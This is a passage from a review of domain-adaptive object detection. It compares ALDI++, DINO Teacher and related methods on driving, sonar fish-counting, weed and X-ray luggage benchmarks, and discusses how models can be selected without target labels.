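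This can only be part of the explanation, because Foggy Cityscapes reuses the boxes from the clear images, so ALDI++ learns from the same wrong boxes as the oracle, but on clear versions of the scenes. Noise would favour ALDI++ only if the teacher's predictions on the foggy images corrected some of the errors. ALDI++ may also benefit from training on both clear and foggy images, while the oracle trains only on foggy ones. With COCO weights, the oracle leads instead, by 0.4 points, so it may have needed more data than the benchmark provides.

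Lavoie and colleagues give a much clearer example of an oracle that is short of data. They adapted a Cityscapes detector to ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in bad weather with only 400 training images per condition. In fog, a model trained on the labelled target images alone scored 48.6, while the source-only model scored 61.2. A share of the gap is meaningless there because the supposed upper bound is below the lower bound. A model trained on labelled images from both domains scored 70.3, which is a more useful ceiling when target labels are few.

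### A large pre-trained model as the teacher

Lavoie and colleagues think a teacher derived from the student is brittle, so their method, DINO Teacher, instead uses a frozen DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters. They train its detection head on source labels, then use it to label the target images once, before the student starts to learn from them.

Lavoie and colleagues' best evidence comes from adapting Cityscapes detectors to BDD100k, which has different streets and a different camera. With a VGG-16 student, training only on Cityscapes gave a score of 29.1, adding a teacher derived from the student raised it to 30.1, and using DINO Teacher instead raised it to 47.8. With a ResNet-50 student, the scores were 37.9, 42.7 and 52.5. In another experiment, the student trained on DINOv2 labels for 5,000 steps and then switched to a teacher derived from itself, and its accuracy fell steadily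 after the switch. Lavoie and colleagues attribute such declines to rare classes, because the student's teacher confidently labels some trucks and buses as cars and the student learns these errors.

These tests used hard targets and an ordinary burn-in, so they don't show that ALDI++ would fail in the same way. The student-derived teacher gained 1.0 point with the weak VGG-16 and 4.8 with the better ResNet-50. This supports the argument for the ALDI++ burn-in, which was that the success of self-distillation depends on the quality of the starting model.

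Under the fairness rule, DINO Teacher's large labelling model counts as a source-only model with a very good backbone, because it has learned from source labels alone. It scores 51.1 on BDD100k, more than the 47.8 of the VGG-16 student that learns from it. The experiment shows that a small detector can gain most of a large one's accuracy in new conditions. This is useful for devices that cannot run a billion-parameter model, but it is different from showing that adaptation beats better pre-training. On ACDC, the student beats its teacher in fog and snow but loses to it at night and in rain.

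Lavoie and colleagues neither cite ALDI++ nor compare their method, DINO Teacher, with it. DINO Teacher scores 55.4 on Foggy Cityscapes with VGG-16, ImageNet weights and 588-pixel images, and they compare this with the published scores of 50.9 for AT and 47.6 for MIC. ALDI++ scores 63.9 even with ImageNet weights, but it uses a better backbone and larger images, so the 8.5-point difference is weak evidence about the methods themselves. The two methods' leads over AT are no better for comparing them, because DINO Teacher's 4.5-point lead is over AT's published score and ALDI++'s 3.5-point lead is over a rebuilt version.

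The same habits continue in 2026. Zhang and colleagues improve on DINO Teacher with SLE-T, which adapts a smaller DINOv2 model so that its features have the same resolution as the student's. SLE-T reaches 57.6 on Foggy Cityscapes and 48.6 on BDD100k, and another new method, ETS, reaches 56.2 on Foggy Cityscapes. All these results use VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues' table still lists MIC at 47.6 beside AT at 50.9, and it omits ALDI++. The best of these scores is below the 59.1 that a ResNet-50 reaches from COCO weights without adaptation.

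Zhang and colleagues reran DINO Teacher on their own hardware, which is better practice than copying its published score. Their rerun scored 53.2 in fog instead of the published 55.4, perhaps because they used smaller images and batches of 4 instead of 16. With a ViT-B teacher, SLE-T beats that rerun by 4.2 points, 3.8 of which come from taking the student's features from an earlier, more detailed layer.

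On ACDC, whether SLE-T beats DINO Teacher depends on which DINO Teacher scores are used. SLE-T beats the rerun of DINO Teacher in all four conditions, by 9.5 points in rain. Against the scores that Lavoie and colleagues published, it wins only in rain and loses in fog, at night and in snow. Running both methods inside ALDI, with the same backbone, weights and image size as ALDI++, would show which approach is better, but neither group reports doing this.

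## Tests outside driving scenes, and the need for target labels

The driving benchmarks don't show whether adaptation helps in rivers or fields, where the objects look nothing like those in large public datasets. *Align and Distill* tests this with its sonar dataset, CFC-DAOD, by adapting a salmon detector from the left bank of the Kenai River to Kenai Channel.

### Salmon at Kenai Channel

The 2022 fish-counting dataset had labelled training frames from the Kenai and labelled test frames from the Channel, but no training frames from the Channel. In *Align and Distill*, Kay and colleagues added 29,089 Channel training frames with about 168,000 boxes, taken from 150 videos that three sonar cameras recorded over two days. Adaptation methods train on these frames without the boxes, while the oracle trains on them with the boxes. The test set is still the 13,091 Channel frames from 2022, with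 about 42,000 boxes. By comparison, the Cityscapes driving dataset has 32,000 boxes in 3,500 images.

Every detector, including the source-only model, receives frames with the background-subtraction and motion channels from the 2022 study, as the fairness rule requires. The table gives AP50 for detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| CFC-DAOD | ImageNet weights | COCO weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 67.3 | 66.7 |
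| UMT | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| SADA | 61.6 | 58.9 |
| PT | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| AT | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| MIC | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| ALDI++ | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| Oracle | 77.1 | 73.8 |

COCO weights raised the source-only score by 15.4 points on Sim10k to Cityscapes, but they lower it by 0.6 on the sonar data, presumably because training on everyday photographs does little to help a detector find fish in sonar images. ALDI++ gains 5.3 points with ImageNet weights, closing 54% of the gap, and 9.4 points with COCO weights, which is more than it gains on either driving benchmark.

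Only ALDI++ and MIC gain this much. With COCO weights, the next-best method, AT, gains 2.4 points, and UMT and SADA fall well below the source-only model. ALDI++ and MIC are the only methods that use MIC's masking, which may explain their success, but Kay and colleagues tested masking alone only in fog. Those results may not apply here, because AT beat MIC by 1.6 points in fog but trails it by 6.4 on this test.

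The latest version of the paper gives two figures for ALDI++'s lead over the next-best method in these results. The abstract gives 0.6 points, which matches the table, but the introduction still has 2.0, the figure from the first version. A lead of 0.6 is too small to rank ALDI++ above MIC, because scores in the fog experiments varied by up to 0.4 points between runs.

"Align and Distill" also states in its text that no method beats a fair oracle on any dataset, and it puts ALDI++ 0.9 points below the oracle on the sonar data. In the COCO column, however, MIC is 1.7 points above the oracle and ALDI++ is 2.3 above. The most likely source of the discrepancy is the COCO oracle's score of 73.8. The ImageNet oracle scores 77.1, and the oracles for two other detectors, ViT-B and YOLO, both score 76.7. If the COCO oracle had scored about 77, ALDI++ would be 0.9 points below it, which matches the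 text. ALDI++ closes 132% of the gap when measured against the COCO oracle as reported, and 90% when the same score is measured against the ImageNet oracle. The 2022 test labels miss many fish, which adds some uncertainty to all of these figures.

Other detectors benefit less. ALDI++ raises a source-only ViT-B from 69.0 to 71.1, still 5.0 points below the adapted ResNet-50. On sonar, then, adapting a small network did more than switching to a larger one, the reverse of the result on the driving benchmarks. Adaptation lowers YOLO's score from 60.2 to 52.4, even though the same YOLO version of the method gained 3.7 points in fog. A fishery that relied on the fog result would have made its detector worse.

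In an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Real World* (Kay et al., 2023), some of the same researchers tried to apply recent adaptation methods to counting fish in sonar video. They found that progress on the standard benchmarks did not necessarily carry over, and that more complex techniques worked better. The later results only partly support the second finding, since ALDI++ does at least as well as MIC without MIC's alignment loss.

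### Weeds in other fields

Prabhakar and colleagues ran ALDI with its default settings on four sets of weed images. Two show cotton and soybean fields from a drone flying at 25 feet, a third (CoFly) is a small drone collection, and the fourth (CottonWeedDet12) contains ground-level photographs. Distillation scored higher than the source-only model on seven of nine source-target pairs and lower on the other two.

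Many of the gains have little practical use because the detector is still poor afterwards. The largest gain came from adapting from soybean to CottonWeedDet12, which raised the score from 18.8 to 36.9. A detector trained on CottonWeedDet12's own labels scores 94.5, so adaptation closed 24% of the gap. Adapting from cotton to CottonWeedDet12 raised the score from 31.8 to 42.3, and adapting from CoFly to soybean raised it from 4.1 to 16.7.

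Distillation lost 7.5 points when adapting from cotton to soybean and 8.0 when adapting from CoFly to CottonWeedDet12. Cotton to soybean was the only pair on which the source-only detector was already fairly good, so adaptation made the detector worse in the one case where a farmer might have used it unadapted.

The comparison even favoured adaptation, because the researchers used labelled target images to choose which saved version of each adapted model to keep, but labelled source images to choose for the source-only models. They acknowledge that tuning ALDI might have improved its results, but a user without target labels would also be unable to tell which settings work in the new field.

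### Scans of luggage

The most favourable independent result comes from *ALDI-RAY* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025), which applied ALDI++ to security screening. It used EDS, a dataset of X-rayed luggage in three parts collected at different times. The detector must find ten kinds of object, such as knives, scissors and power banks. The researchers trained on each part in turn and adapted to each of the others, for six transfers in total. With a VGG-16 backbone, the mean average precision across the six transfers was 40.2 for a source-only model, 54.8 for the best earlier method (PSN) and 56.4 for ALDI++. ALDI++ beat PSN on four transfers and lost on the two that had the second part as the target.

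The gain of 16.2 points over the source-only model overstates the effect of adaptation. That model is a plain Faster R-CNN, apparently without the strong distortions and weight averaging that ALDI++ uses, so part of the gain may come from better training. The scores for PSN and the other earlier methods come from the 2022 paper that introduced PSN, and nobody retrained them under the same conditions as ALDI++. *Align and Distill* set out to replace this kind of comparison.

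The study's two sets of results are also inconsistent. When scores are averaged over the ten kinds of object instead of the six transfers, PSN still gets 54.8, but the source-only model gets 49.6 and ALDI++ gets 62.0. ALDI++'s gain over source-only shrinks to about 12 points, while its lead over PSN grows from 1.6 to 7.2. There is no oracle, so we can't tell how much of the gap ALDI++ closed.

The backbone mattered more than the adaptation method. Heidari and colleagues also ran ALDI++ with a feature pyramid network and with a vision transformer, which raised the average over the six transfers to 68.1 and 72.5 respectively. They did not report source-only scores for these two detectors, so how much adaptation helped them is unknown.

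### How to choose a model without target labels

Training a detector produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose one, along with settings such as the learning rate. *Align and Distill* made these choices using labelled target images, and it reports that all earlier published work on DAOD did the same. A real user of DAOD has no such labels, so Kay and colleagues describe their own results, and everyone else's, as only an upper bound on what adaptation can do.

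CFC-DAOD's rules go further and let researchers select models on the test set itself. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so selecting a model and reporting its accuracy on the same images overstates that accuracy. With 13,091 test frames, this effect is probably small. A greater concern is that accuracy on the target can fall during self-distillation, as it did in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Lavoie and colleagues. Researchers can use the labels to stop training when accuracy peaks, but a fishery without labels has to guess when to stop.

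The best evidence on how much performance suffers when researchers have to guess which model is best without target labels comes from image classification. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with official code, 33 used target labels to select models. Six papers described a selection procedure that needs no labels, but the code for five of them used target labels.

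They then trained a large number of models on eleven adaptation tasks and used label-free scoring rules to choose among them. The best rule gives high scores to models that make confident predictions and spread them over all the classes. The models selected with this rule averaged about 69% accuracy, compared with 83% for models selected with labels. Another rule, soft neighbourhood density, gives high scores to models that place target images close together in their feature space. A broken model that maps every image to the same point therefore scores very well, and on all eleven tasks the model selected with this rule did no better than random guessing. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost through poor selection was much larger than the differences between adaptation algorithms.

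Those rules had to choose between algorithms as well as between checkpoints. A larger study, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), tested how well rules choose between checkpoints of the same algorithm, using a million checkpoints from ten algorithms and 31 tasks. With the most reliable rule for each algorithm, checkpoints chosen without labels scored on average 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points lower than those chosen with labels.

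For six of the ten algorithms, the most reliable rule was to pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source images. On the twelve tasks from DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, the source-only model from before adaptation began did best on source images, so this rule almost always picked it and the user would have gained nothing from the adaptation.

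*Align and Distill* cites both studies as evidence that adaptation may bring no improvement under realistic selection. In the 2022 study, however, one combination beat the source-only model on 30 of 31 tasks. It paired minimum class confusion, an algorithm that trains a classifier not to split its confidence between classes, with ClassAMI, a selection rule from Musgrave and colleagues. ClassAMI clusters images by their features and checks whether the clusters agree with the predicted classes.

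However, Musgrave and colleagues used the labels of those 30 tasks to find that ClassAMI suited this algorithm. They excluded the remaining task, which adapts a digit classifier to coloured backgrounds, as an outlier. On that task the algorithm with ClassAMI scored 49.9%, below the source-only model's 57.6%. One task is weak evidence, but it is the only one whose labels were not used to choose the rule.

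If label-free selection lowered detectors' scores as much as it lowered these classifiers' scores, it would erase the 1.0-point gain of ALDI++ on Sim10k to Cityscapes and leave at least a third of its 9.4-point gain on sonar. This comparison is rough at best, because AP50 and classification accuracy are different measures, and a selection rule for detectors would have to evaluate boxes as well as classes.

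Later work has tried to make label-free selection better and more common. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) covers more scoring rules and adaptation settings, and shows that selection improves when the rules score target images held back from training. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compares adaptation methods under realistic selection on several types of data besides images.

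### Labelling a few target images

A user who can get a few target labels could use them to choose a model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025), which Beery also co-authored, proposes a method for this called CODA. It starts with a pool of candidate models and their predictions on unlabelled images. If all the candidates agree on an image, its label does little to identify the best one, so CODA selects images whose labels would help tell the candidates apart, and a person labels them. After each label, CODA updates the estimated probability that each candidate is the best.

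On 26 benchmark tasks, CODA cut the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. A fishery could include the source-only model in the pool with the adapted ones and spot a failure like YOLO's at the Channel. But CODA works with classifiers, so someone would first have to extend it to detectors, whose predictions can differ on where an object is and how many there are.

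Musgrave and colleagues object to using labels this way. In their 2021 paper, they argue that any labelled target images should go into training, because some labelled data is better than none. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this option for weed detection by further training the source-only detectors on 5, 10 or 25 labelled target images, repeating each experiment with several random choices of images. For the cotton and soybean fields, each image is a 640-pixel tile, so 25 of them cover much less ground than 25 drone photographs.

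| Source and target | Source-only | Best adapted | 5 labelled images | 25 labelled images | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton to soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| CottonWeedDet12 to soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| CoFly to soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| Soybean to cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
| CottonWeedDet12 to cotton | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 43.2 |
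| CoFly to cotton | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 41.3 |

When soybean was the target, using five labelled images gave scores 16 to 31 points higher than adaptation. With 25 images, the detector from the cotton field scored 80.0, compared with 76.8 for a detector trained on all the soybean labels but no cotton images. Cotton was a much harder target. Neither adaptation nor 25 labelled images produced a usable detector for it, and only the full training set made a large difference.

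The researchers used more target labels than the table shows, because they again picked checkpoints with a labelled target validation set. Someone with only five labelled images would have to stop training at a fixed point or hold some of the five back for validation. The choice of images also matters when the source is a poor match. From CoFly to soybean, the score with five images had a standard deviation of 15.3 points across random draws, compared with 4.3 from cotton to soybean.

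A user could also combine adaptation with a few labels, by adapting a detector first and then training it on the labelled images. Prabhakar and colleagues always started from the source-only detector, so their results don't show whether the combination would do better. CFC-DAOD would be a good dataset for testing this, because all of its Channel training frames have boxes. So far, its published results only compare detectors trained with no Channel labels to those trained with all 168,000.
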